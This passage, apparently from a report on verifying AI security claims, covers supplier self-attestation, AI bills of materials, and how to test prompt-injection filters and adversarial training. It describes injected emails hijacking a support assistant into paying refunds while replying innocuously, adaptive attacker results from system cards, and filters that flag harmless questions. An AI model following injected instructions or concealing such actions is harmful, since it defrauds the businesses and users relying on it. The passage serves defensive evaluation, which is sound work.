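Suppliers can also score themselves too highly without meaning to lie. The Cyber AB (2026), a non-profit body that accredits the firms that inspect US defence contractors' security, had to meet the same security standard as those contractors. It assessed itself first, then paid for a practice assessment, and finally underwent a government assessment. It concedes that, despite its best efforts, its self-assessments were less rigorous than the other two. It blames a conflict of interest that most companies share,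 which is that IT staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own poor work. The Cyber AB exists to promote outside inspection, so its general praise of inspection deserves some scepticism, but an organisation has little to gain from admitting that it assessed itself too generously.

### Three attempts at Johns Hopkins

These problems can remain even when a supplier publishes its model. A team at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) met several of them while documenting a model whose weights anyone can download. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects, during which the team gave up collecting statements and ran tests instead.

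In the first pilot, Smurf, the team designed an AIBOM schema with about 60 fields in ten categories, including the model's architecture, training data, testing, deployment and ethical risks. One field was for safeguards or controls to prevent misuse. The schema could make the supply chain far more transparent, but many entries depended on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could verify. The team also found that a complete form was not enough to understand the model's security, and that filling in forms by hand would be too much work for a large number of models.

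For the second pilot, the team tried the schema on the laboratory's internal AI platform, OPAL, and filled it in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the answers required information that was unpublished or unverified. Someone who downloads the weights, for example, can't use them to check how the developer chose its training data. Nathanson and colleagues concluded that a form should concentrate on what someone can check. They suggested that each answer include its type of source, a link, a level of confidence and notes, and that "Undisclosed by publisher" be an acceptable answer.

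Their other suggestions address some of the obstacles above. Each question should relate to a particular threat. For example, a question about prompt injection should ask what the publisher has done to mitigate it. Each question should also come with an explanation of why it matters, what a good answer looks like and what the reviewer should do next. Developers and deployers should get separate questions, because a developer controls the training while a deployer controls the servers and patches. The shop in Warsaw would then have to answer questions about its own translation service.

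A bill of materials lists a system's contents, but not how they interact to create vulnerabilities. The team found that better questions could not remove this limitation, so it replaced the questionnaire with automated scans in the third pilot, AI Risk Scanning (AIRS).

AIRS has 41 fields in five categories, and a tool fills in many of them by examining the model's files or running the model. The team tried it on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Two of the checks worked as intended:

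- **Loader check.** Some file formats for models can contain code that runs as soon as a computer opens the file. The team allowed only formats that can't do this, and the software blocked a test file in an unsafe format.
- **Hash check.** The team recorded a SHA-256 hash for each of the files that hold the weights. It then changed a single byte in one of them, and the software rejected the altered file.

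Both checks have a definite answer, and anyone with the files can repeat them. They resemble the search for Log4j in that respect.

The third check was a probe for contamination, meaning that particular material was in the model's training data. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and it tends to give higher probabilities to text it saw in training. The probe uses these probabilities to try to rank contaminated items above clean ones. Its success is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen contaminated item ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5 on average. With a sample size of 30, the AUC was 0.646 for the contaminated set and 0.512 for the control.

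This signal is weak, and it also seems noisy. When the threshold is set so that the probe wrongly flags 5% of clean items, a probe that was only guessing should also flag about 5% of the other items. The team's probe flagged 26.7% of them in the control run, compared with 50% in the contaminated run. In a related experiment on OLMo-7B-Instruct, the team compared two datasets it treated as part of the model's training with two it treated as outside it, and the probabilities for the two groups overlapped heavily. Nathanson and colleagues present the probes as a way to decide what to examine more closely, not as grounds for certification. The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to confirm a claim about adversarial training from the weights alone, since part of that claim is that the model saw certain attacks in training.

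Much of what a shop would want to know is outside the scope of AIRS. The team limited the framework to threats that it could check from the model itself. They left out connected tools, document stores, agents and deployment, and specifically excluded application-layer attacks such as prompt injection through tools. There is an optional field for the results of jailbreak tests, which measure how easily users can talk a model out of its restrictions. All eight mandatory fields are about the model's identity or packaging. It was sensible to limit the scope to what can be verified, but as a result the support assistant's filter doesn't appear at all. A shop that only rents access to the assistant has no files to scan anyway, and would have to take the company's results on trust.

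### Where the results would go

Nathanson and colleagues also checked whether the existing formats had a place for this kind of information. They compared 26 of the 41 fields with SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6.

| AIRS category | Fields compared | Matched in SPDX 3.0 | Matched in CycloneDX 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and release integrity | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Packaging and file safety | 5 | 0 | 2 |
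| Structure and adapters | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Runtime probes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation and disclosure | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 9 | 7 |

Fourteen of the fields, including all three for probes, had no match in either SPDX or CycloneDX. Nathanson and colleagues describe the overlap with SPDX as strong on identity and evaluation and the overlap with CycloneDX as minimal, but the counts differ by only two, with nine matches for SPDX and seven for CycloneDX.

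They also never mention CycloneDX declarations, which have been part of the format since version 1.6, the version they examined. A supplier could attach a probe's results as evidence for a claim in a declaration. The comparison therefore shows only that CycloneDX had no dedicated field for such results in October 2025, when they reviewed it. A dedicated field would still make results from different suppliers easier to compare.

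### A form for software suppliers

Self-declaration has a longer record in other areas of security, and the US government has tried it on a large scale. The May 2021 executive order that led to the first minimum elements for SBOMs also told the standards agency NIST to write guidance on secure software development. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) reports that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directed federal agencies in 2022 and 2023 to obtain attestations from their software suppliers that the suppliers had followed NIST's guidance, and that CISA had to design a common form and a central repository for the signed copies. The White House approved the form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*.

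OMB ended the mandate less than two years later, withdrawing both directives on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaints about "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. OMB also objected that the old policy had kept agencies from tailoring requirements to their own needs and had neglected insecure hardware. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) explains that agencies may still use the form and may decide whether to ask for SBOMs.

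Some in the industry did not consider the form a burden. Lipner's *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* gives the view of SAFECode, an industry group for software security. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. It reasoned that a company with a mature security programme would meet the requirements anyway and produce records of its work in doing so.

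The reasons quoted from M-26-05 don't include suppliers signing false forms, so the episode is poor evidence on whether companies tell the truth in attestations. It does show that a declaration can lose official backing when its readers doubt that it improves security. The form also covered process, as an entry for adversarial training does, so a supplier could follow every practice on it and still ship a vulnerable product.

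### Scores that fell by hundreds of points

Defence contracting offers better evidence because the government sometimes checks what contractors report. US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171. A contractor starts with a score of 110 and loses points for each requirement it misses, with larger deductions for the more important ones, so the lowest possible score is −203. The contractor can calculate this score itself, but the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns a self-generated score a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor produced it.

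An earlier audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019), supports that caution. Auditors assessed nine contractors from a sample of 26 and found deficiencies at all nine. The problems included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication and unrepaired vulnerabilities. The contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors had put the minimum controls in place. However, the auditors assessed only nine of more than 12,000 companies and did not choose them in a way that allows statistical conclusions about the rest.

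Later cases show how far a company's own score can be from an outside assessment. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) reports that LOGZONE, a contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors gave it −170 in 2024. MORSECORP, in Massachusetts, reported 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true figure was −142, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. MORSECORP did not correct its official score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

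These gaps of 280 and 246 points are not typical, since cases reach the Justice Department because something has gone badly wrong. Part of each gap could also reflect changes made between the two scores, though a company would have to dismantle most of its security to fall that far. Many contractors also report low scores. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the average self-reported score in a survey commissioned by the security company CyberSheath was 51, up from 33 the year before. If most contractors freely inflated their scores, the average would presumably be nearer to 110.

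Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that, in the same survey, the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89% to 65% in a year. That drop is a reason to distrust the improvement in scores. CyberSheath has a commercial interest in contractors' doubts, but the contractors reported those doubts themselves.

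The Pentagon responded to the 2019 audit by creating a certification programme, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The programme would have required outside assessments for many contractors from November 2026, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended that phase because of its cost to suppliers. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the underlying security obligations remain, and the department will enforce them through self-assessments and some government-led assessments. The department is therefore again relying largely on self-assessment scores, which are rated low-confidence under its own methodology.

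### How far the comparison holds

It is relatively easy to show that a defence contractor's score is false, because the contractor and the government use the same 110 requirements and scoring method, and an assessor can check whether a login page requires a second factor. Suppliers and buyers of AI systems have no such common list for prompt-injection controls. If the company reports that its filter blocks 94% of attacks and the shop measures 70%, the company can reply, perhaps correctly, that the shop used harder attacks.

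The defence scores also depend mainly on whether a company has put certain measures in place. Even there, a good score doesn't guarantee security. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, described compliance as a check at one point in time and distinguished it from security. The problem is worse for an AI filter, because the shop cares about much more than whether the filter exists. The government could also send assessors into LOGZONE's systems, whereas a small shop can't do this with its software supplier unless the contract allows it.

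The shop has one advantage over the Pentagon, which is that it can test the security control directly. It can send the assistant as many emails containing injected instructions as it likes without anyone's help, whereas a Pentagon official can't tell from a contractor's deliveries whether its staff use strong passwords.

### Liability instead of proof

A defender of self-declaration could accept all these obstacles and still argue that the shop doesn't need to verify the statement in advance. If the company signs the statement and would owe a large sum if it were false, it has a reason to check its own filter first. The shop could then rely on the declaration as a buyer relies on a seller's warranty, without taking the product apart.

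The US False Claims Act lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, which can include claims for work that did not meet a contract's security terms. LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations, with no finding of liability, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. Half of the sum was restitution. The two contracts were worth about $680,000 in total, according to 256 Today's *DOJ’s Huntsville cybersecurity settlement sends message to defense contractors*, so the settlement equaled roughly three quarters of their value. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million and admitted the facts about its scores. In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims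 Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege any specific attack or data breach.

These sums are large, but a penalty deters a company only if it thinks it is likely enough to be caught. Suppose listing a filter it doesn't have would win the company $100,000, and exposure would cost it $400,000. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of exposure is below one in four. The Cyber AB argues that self-attestation failed in defence contracting even with the False Claims Act in force. The cases above at least show that the threat of liability didn't prevent some very large errors.

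In both cases, someone who could look inside the company discovered the error. A whistleblower brought the case against MORSECORP and received $851,000 of the settlement. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* emphasises that a government audit uncovered LOGZONE's error. Even so, more than four and a half years passed between LOGZONE's perfect score and its settlement, and an AI supplier might replace its model and filter several times in that period.

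A shop that buys the support assistant with its own money can't use the False Claims Act, which protects public funds. It would have to rely on its contract or on general misrepresentation law, and no government assessor will gather the evidence for it. Liability can also make declarations worse, because a supplier that may have to pay for a false statement has a motive to write one too vague to be false. The supplier can also leave out the statement entirely, because the G7's security controls element is voluntary.

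The shop can reduce both problems by using the contract to require specific entries, such as the filter's version and the channels it covers, and to make the company keep the filter's logs and a history of its settings. If thieves later obtain refunds through injected emails, those records may show whether the filter checked the emails and what score it gave them. Without the records, the company could claim that the emails were among the 6% of attacks it had always said would get through, and the shop would have little evidence to dispute that.

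## What evidence would show that a prompt-injection filter works?

The company that sells the support assistant reports that its filter blocked 940 of 1,000 injection attempts and 20 of 2,000 harmless messages. A shop can require figures like these in its contract and can also pay a testing firm to run separate tests. To judge how strong this evidence is, the shop needs to know roughly how the filter classifies messages.

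### A score and a threshold

The company's filter is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into groups. Its developers collect examples of injected instructions and of ordinary messages, label each one, and train a small language model to tell them apart. The classifier gives each email a score between 0 and 1, and the company has set the threshold at 0.80. An email that scores 0.80 does not necessarily have an 80% chance of being an attack, because the developers may have trained the classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, while nearly all of a shop's mail is harmless.

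The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Both fall when the company raises the threshold. The middle row of the table below shows the company's own result, and the other two rows show made-up figures that follow the usual pattern.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged, of 1,000 | Harmless messages flagged, of 2,000 |
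|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 985 | 160 |
| 0.80 | 940 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 780 | 2 |

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. A supplier that quotes only a detection rate can choose the threshold in the top row and advertise 98.5% without telling customers that the filter also blocks 8% of their legitimate mail.

Strict filters can flag plainly innocent text. Claude Fable 5, a model that the US company Anthropic released in June 2026, had filters against misuse in biology and hacking that handed flagged requests to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered one. Anthropic has since loosened these filters. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026),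 Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and it describes the new safeguards as equally robust. Fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, so the drop is an improvement only if the filters still catch the same share of attacks.

### What 475 out of 500 means

Suppose the shop's testing firm sends the filter 500 attacks of its own, and the filter flags 475. The detection rate is 95%, but another 500 attacks from the same source would probably have given a slightly different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the firm repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

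(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.95, n = 500 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 92.7% to 96.6%. The company's figure of 94% falls inside that range, so the two results are consistent. A firm whose filter caught 19 of 20 attacks could also report 95%, but its interval would run from 76% to 99%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If all 500 attacks were in English, it applies only to English attacks. Testing 5,000 more English attacks would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the filter handles attacks in Polish.

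A 95% detection rate also sounds safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from the security firm Gray Swan, whose attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. They were lower probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times in a hard one will probably keep failing. Assuming independence can also give a rate that is too low, since an attacker may learn from each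 failure. Measuring success at several numbers of attempts is therefore safer than calculating it from one. US government evaluators did this in early tests of AI agents, which are models that can take actions. According to Weights & Biases, repeating the attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%.

The company can also make repeated attempts harder. An attacker who needs 20 tries will usually trigger the filter on the first, so the company could suspend an account after one flagged message and have a person review it. This would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 64% to 5% per account, though the attacker could open another account. OWASP recommends a milder measure, limiting how often each user can query the model, because many attacks depend on experimentation.

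However, suspending people over one flagged message is risky because most flagged messages are harmless. Suppose one message in 10,000 is an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. In a million messages, it would flag 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged messages, fewer than one in 100, would be attacks.

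How much this matters depends on the number of messages. A shop that gets 1,000 messages a day would have about ten false alarms a day, which an employee can easily read. A marketplace with ten million messages a day would have 100,000, and staff who know that 99 alarms in 100 are false may stop reading them carefully. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the testing firm would need about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms, rather than the 2,000 the company tested.

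### Did the attacker get the refund?

To test the filter alone, a tester feeds it text and counts what it flags. This test is easy to run and repeat, and it helps in choosing a threshold. But the filter's score matters only if the filter stops thieves from getting refunds. To test the whole system, the tester sets up the assistant with dummy orders and a dummy payment account, delivers attacks by email, chat and every other channel, and counts how often an attack moves money. This gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their goal under the stated conditions.

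A test of the filter alone could not show how many attacks would succeed against the whole system. The filter misses 5% of attacks, and the company claims that the model follows 8% of injected instructions when the filter is off. If the filter's misses were unrelated to the model's mistakes, 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.4% of attacks would succeed. If the model tends to follow the same attacks that the filter misses, up to 5% could succeed. Instructions hidden in attachments bypass the filter, so 8% of those would succeed.

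The tester also needs a reliable way to tell whether an attack succeeded, and reading the assistant's replies is not enough. Dziemian (2026) describes a Gray Swan competition in which participants tried to hijack AI agents without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models, and none of the models withstood them all. An assistant hijacked in this way could send a polite reply about the parcel while paying the refund. In the browser tests described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a program inside each test environment checks whether the injection achieved its aim. (A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model.)

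Running the same attacks with and without each safeguard helps show whether it works. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.5 working as a browser agent, against an attacker that adapted its approach and had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could easily be chance. An inventory entry of "safeguards: yes" would have been true of both the older safeguards, which made no clear difference, and the improved ones, which stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

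### A fixed test and a persistent attacker

The simplest test set is a fixed list of known attacks. A supplier can rerun it after every update, and a buyer can use it to compare suppliers. But developers can tune their filters to a public list, perhaps unintentionally if it ends up in their training data. A high score may then show only that the filter catches the attacks on the list. Defences that passed fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapted their methods to the defence.

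Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran experiments on agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection through material that an agent reads. It concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, because probing can reveal new weaknesses in systems that already resist known attacks. Fixed tests also stop being informative once models do well on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's older prompt-injection tests because recent models score too near the maximum for the tests to show further progress.

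Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, from September 2026, shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker and gave it 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. It then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more diverse attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. Anthropic reports both sets of results with and without its probes, which do the same job as the support assistant's filter. They inspect the material a model retrieves and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, with the models reasoning before they answered.

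| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Someone choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the older attacker's results would have picked Opus 5, which let through fewer than a third as many attacks. But against the stronger attacker, Opus 5 let through far more. The probes cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters in both tests, but for Sonnet 5 the reduction fell from about 70% with the older attacker to about 19% with the stronger one.

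Measuring success per attempt also makes a defense look better than measuring success per scenario. With probes on, the stronger attacker succeeded in 12.80% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

These numbers, including the 56.87%, don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same 40 scenarios that it used in the test, and Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and risk detection if they try 200 times. These objections apply less to the comparison between attackers, because a supplier that had run only the older one would not have known how its safeguards would cope with a better one.

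Anthropic's best result came from a different kind of test, which made ten attack attempts against Fable 5.1 in each of 110 browser environments. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. With the probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions, none did. Zero successes in 110 environments is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar environments. The testers had also developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and reused them on the newer models, so an attacker working against the new safeguards might have found a way through.

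### Which model took the test?

Some of Fable 5.1's results come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Like its predecessor, Fable 5.1 has a misuse filter that sends requests that look like hacking to Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older attacker, the filter sent over 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests in that test and 2,826 against the stronger attacker. In both tests, attacks succeeded only against Opus 4.8.

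The 56.87% is still the right figure for customers, who would get the same handover in practice, but not for a claim about Fable 5.1's own weights. One safeguard also undermined another, because a filter meant to prevent hacking sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack. A list of controls would show both safeguards as present, and only a test of the whole system would reveal the problem.

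### One model, several scores

Even for a single model, published results vary with the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. CAISI recommends looking at results for each task as well as the average. The support assistant reads messages and calls a refund tool, so a shop would learn little about it from a coding score.

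Results also depend on the test set, which can change while keeping the same name. Gray Swan maintains a benchmark built from attacks that worked in its competitions. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* put Opus 5's attack success rate on this benchmark at 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. By then Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and had changed the set-up so that misuse filters could pass requests to other models. A buyer comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that Opus 5 had become less secure.

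Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differ even more. OpenAI reports that the share of indirect injection attempts its models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which leaves 0.21% that succeed. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a note by a German consultancy, reports a failure rate of 8.5% for the model, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5. Since 4.8% is Opus 5's result after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, the 8.5% presumably comes from there too. It is about 40 times the rate in OpenAI's internal test, but both figures can be correct, because OpenAI's test averages over single queries and uses an automated attacker that OpenAI also trains its models against.

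Comparisons between developers are harder still. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% after 15 attempts, the best model from another developer had 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with their misuse filters on but without the injection probes. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The gap is probably too large for differences in safeguards to explain fully, but a buyer can't tell how much of it comes from the models themselves.

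### Limiting what an injected instruction can do

All of these results depend on the attacker's skill. A shop can reduce that dependence by limiting what the assistant can do. Suppose the payment software accepts a refund request from the assistant only for an order placed by the person who wrote the email, only to the card that paid for it, and only up to €50 unless an employee approves. Even if a customer's injected demand for €400 got past the filter and the model requested the refund, the payment software would refuse to pay it without that approval.

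Google's *Controls*, a list of safeguards for AI systems, includes both approaches. It matches input validation, the filter's job, to the risk of prompt injection, and restricted permissions to other risks, including rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data. This seems right, because a €50 limit reduces the harm from a successful injection without making the model any harder to fool. *Controls* assigns responsibility for permissions to the organisations that use a model, so the company can set them even if the developer of its main model discloses nothing.

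The limit has to be enforced outside the model. If the assistant's instructions forbid refunds above €50, an injected instruction can contradict them. OWASP similarly says that containment of a compromised agent must work at the infrastructure level and should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

A limit of this kind is much easier to state than a filter's performance, and easier to check. The claim "Support-assistant 5.2 cannot refund more than €50 without an employee's approval" needs no test set, threshold or number of attempts. A tester can use the assistant's login to request refunds of €50, €50.01 and €400 from the payment software, without writing any injected emails. If the software pays €50.01 without approval, the claim is false, whereas one missed attack is almost no evidence about a claimed detection rate of 95%. The rule is probably in a settings file, which the company can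 list with a hash. It would fall under access controls, one of the general examples in the G7 elements.

The shop can also work out the most it could lose. If the payment software stops unapproved refunds at €1,000 a day, thieves can't take more than that in a day by this route, even if the filter catches none of their emails. A detection rate can't guarantee such a limit, because the loss would still depend on how many emails the thieves send and how well they write them.

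Permission limits also have weaknesses. The software that enforces them can contain bugs, and the tester may not think of every way around them, such as two refunds of €40 on one order or a separate tool for issuing store credit. They also don't prevent harm within the limit, so the assistant could still pay out €49 many times or give a customer false information. Limits make the assistant less useful too, because a customer with an honest claim for €60 has to wait for an employee, much as they would after a false positive from a filter. An employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day may stop reading the requests. Some assistants need broad permissions, such as one that reads all of a manager's mail and can reply to anyone, and their security depends more on the filter.

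Some safeguards look like permission limits but need the same evidence as filters. The classifier that Anthropic added in its browser test checks the model's actions, but it estimates whether an action is dangerous and will sometimes be wrong. A supplier that uses such a classifier should report the classifier's error rates, because a tester can check a fixed rule with three requests but can't check "blocks dangerous actions" that way.

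It makes sense to set the support assistant's limits before deciding how good its filter has to be, because a missed attack that can cost at most €50 matters far less than one that can cost any amount.

### The minimum test record

A filter's test results still need enough detail for someone else to interpret them and, ideally, repeat the test. The testing firm's record for the support assistant could go into the bill of materials as evidence for the company's claim about the filter. It could look like this, again with made-up figures.

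| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | support-assistant 5.2 with its main model and any backup models, by version; inbound-filter 2.3.1, threshold 0.80; refund limit €50 |
| Test set | 500 unpublished attacks by email, chat and order note; 2,000 harmless messages from the shop's own mail; 40 scenarios for the adaptive test |
| Attacker's knowledge and attempts | Fixed test: no knowledge of the filter, one attempt per attack. Adaptive test: knows that there is a filter, sees the replies, can use attachments, 50 attempts per scenario |
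| Filter's detection rate | Fixed test: 475 of 500, 95% (interval 92.7% to 96.6%) |
| Attack success rate | Fixed test: 6 of 500, 1.2% (0.6% to 2.6%). Adaptive test: 11 of 40 scenarios, 27.5% (16% to 43%) |
| False-positive rate | 24 of 2,000, 1.2% (0.8% to 1.8%) |
| Tester | An outside firm, paid by the shop |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |

The interval for the adaptive test is wide because the firm calculated it from 40 scenarios rather than 2,000 attempts. The 50 attempts at each scenario are closely related, so counting them separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

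The entry for the system version has to cover settings as well as version numbers. In earlier tests of Claude models, Gray Swan labelled some runs "without thinking", meaning that the model answered without reasoning first. But the models in those runs had been reasoning, because Anthropic's software had changed its default. Anthropic published corrected results in September 2026. For Opus 5 in the computer-use test, the attack success rate was 0.18% with one setting and 3.57% with the other.

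Naming the tester matters because a supplier can choose what to emphasise even when all its figures are accurate. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5, a version of the same model with looser misuse filters. Researchers who analysed the card noted that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. According to Simula, a Norwegian research institute, they objected that the card gave this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The testing firm hired by the shop has less reason to flatter the supplier, although it may want the shop to hire it again.

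The firm must also decide whether to publish its attacks. If it does, anyone can repeat the test, but the company can tune its filter to those attacks before the next test. If it keeps them secret, the shop has to trust that they were reasonable. As a compromise, the firm can publish a hash of the attack file before the test and release the file a year later, when it has moved on to new attacks. A matching hash would show that the firm had not changed the attacks after seeing the results.

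## What evidence would show that a model was trained to resist attack?

The company that sells the support assistant also lists "adversarial robustness training". A tester can measure a filter's effect by repeating the attacks with the filter switched off, but can't remove training from a finished model in the same way. The shop also needs separate evidence for the company's claims that the training took place and that the model now resists attacks.

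A model can go through safety training and gain little resistance to a particular kind of attack. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open language model of that name, safety training raised the model's average share of safe responses by about 26 percentage points, to 77.48%. On the prompt-injection part of the test, the score rose only from 54.58% to 56.57%.

A model can also do well in a test without any such training. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reports results for models before and after training against prompt injection. Before this training, attacks on the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded 3.4% of the time in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 26.7% for the much larger Qwen3.6-27B. But the small model also completed only 43.3% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 89.7% for the large one, so it may not have been capable enough to do what the attacker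 wanted. In SEP, a benchmark with simpler instructions, 97.3% of attacks on the small model succeeded.

### The formula behind the phrase

For image classifiers, adversarial training has an exact meaning. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights so that it makes few mistakes on the training examples. Adversarial training adjusts them so that it makes few mistakes on the worst version of each example that an attacker could produce within a set limit:

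min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

- *x* is an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and *y* is its correct label.
- *θ* stands for the weights, and *f_θ* is the model with those weights.
- *δ* is the attacker's change to the input, so *x + δ* is the attacked image.
- *‖δ‖* is the size of the change, and *ε* is the largest size allowed.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
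- *E* is the average over the training data.

The developers start with the inner part of the formula, searching for the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most. They then adjust the weights to lower the average of these worst losses, and search again because the old changes may no longer be the worst for the new weights.

An entry that claims adversarial training means little without ε, the limit on how much an attack may change the input. In a small student study, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) attacked ordinary image classifiers with ε values between 0.001 and 0.5. MobileNet, one of these classifiers, identified 99.49% of handwritten digits correctly without an attack. Under an attack that shifts the pixels in a single step, its accuracy ranged from 96.06% down to 10.22%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.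 If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each pixel, an ε of 0.001 allows a change of less than one brightness step in a normal image file. An ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn the picture a uniform grey, which no classifier could read. A supplier that trained against either limit could truthfully claim adversarial training.

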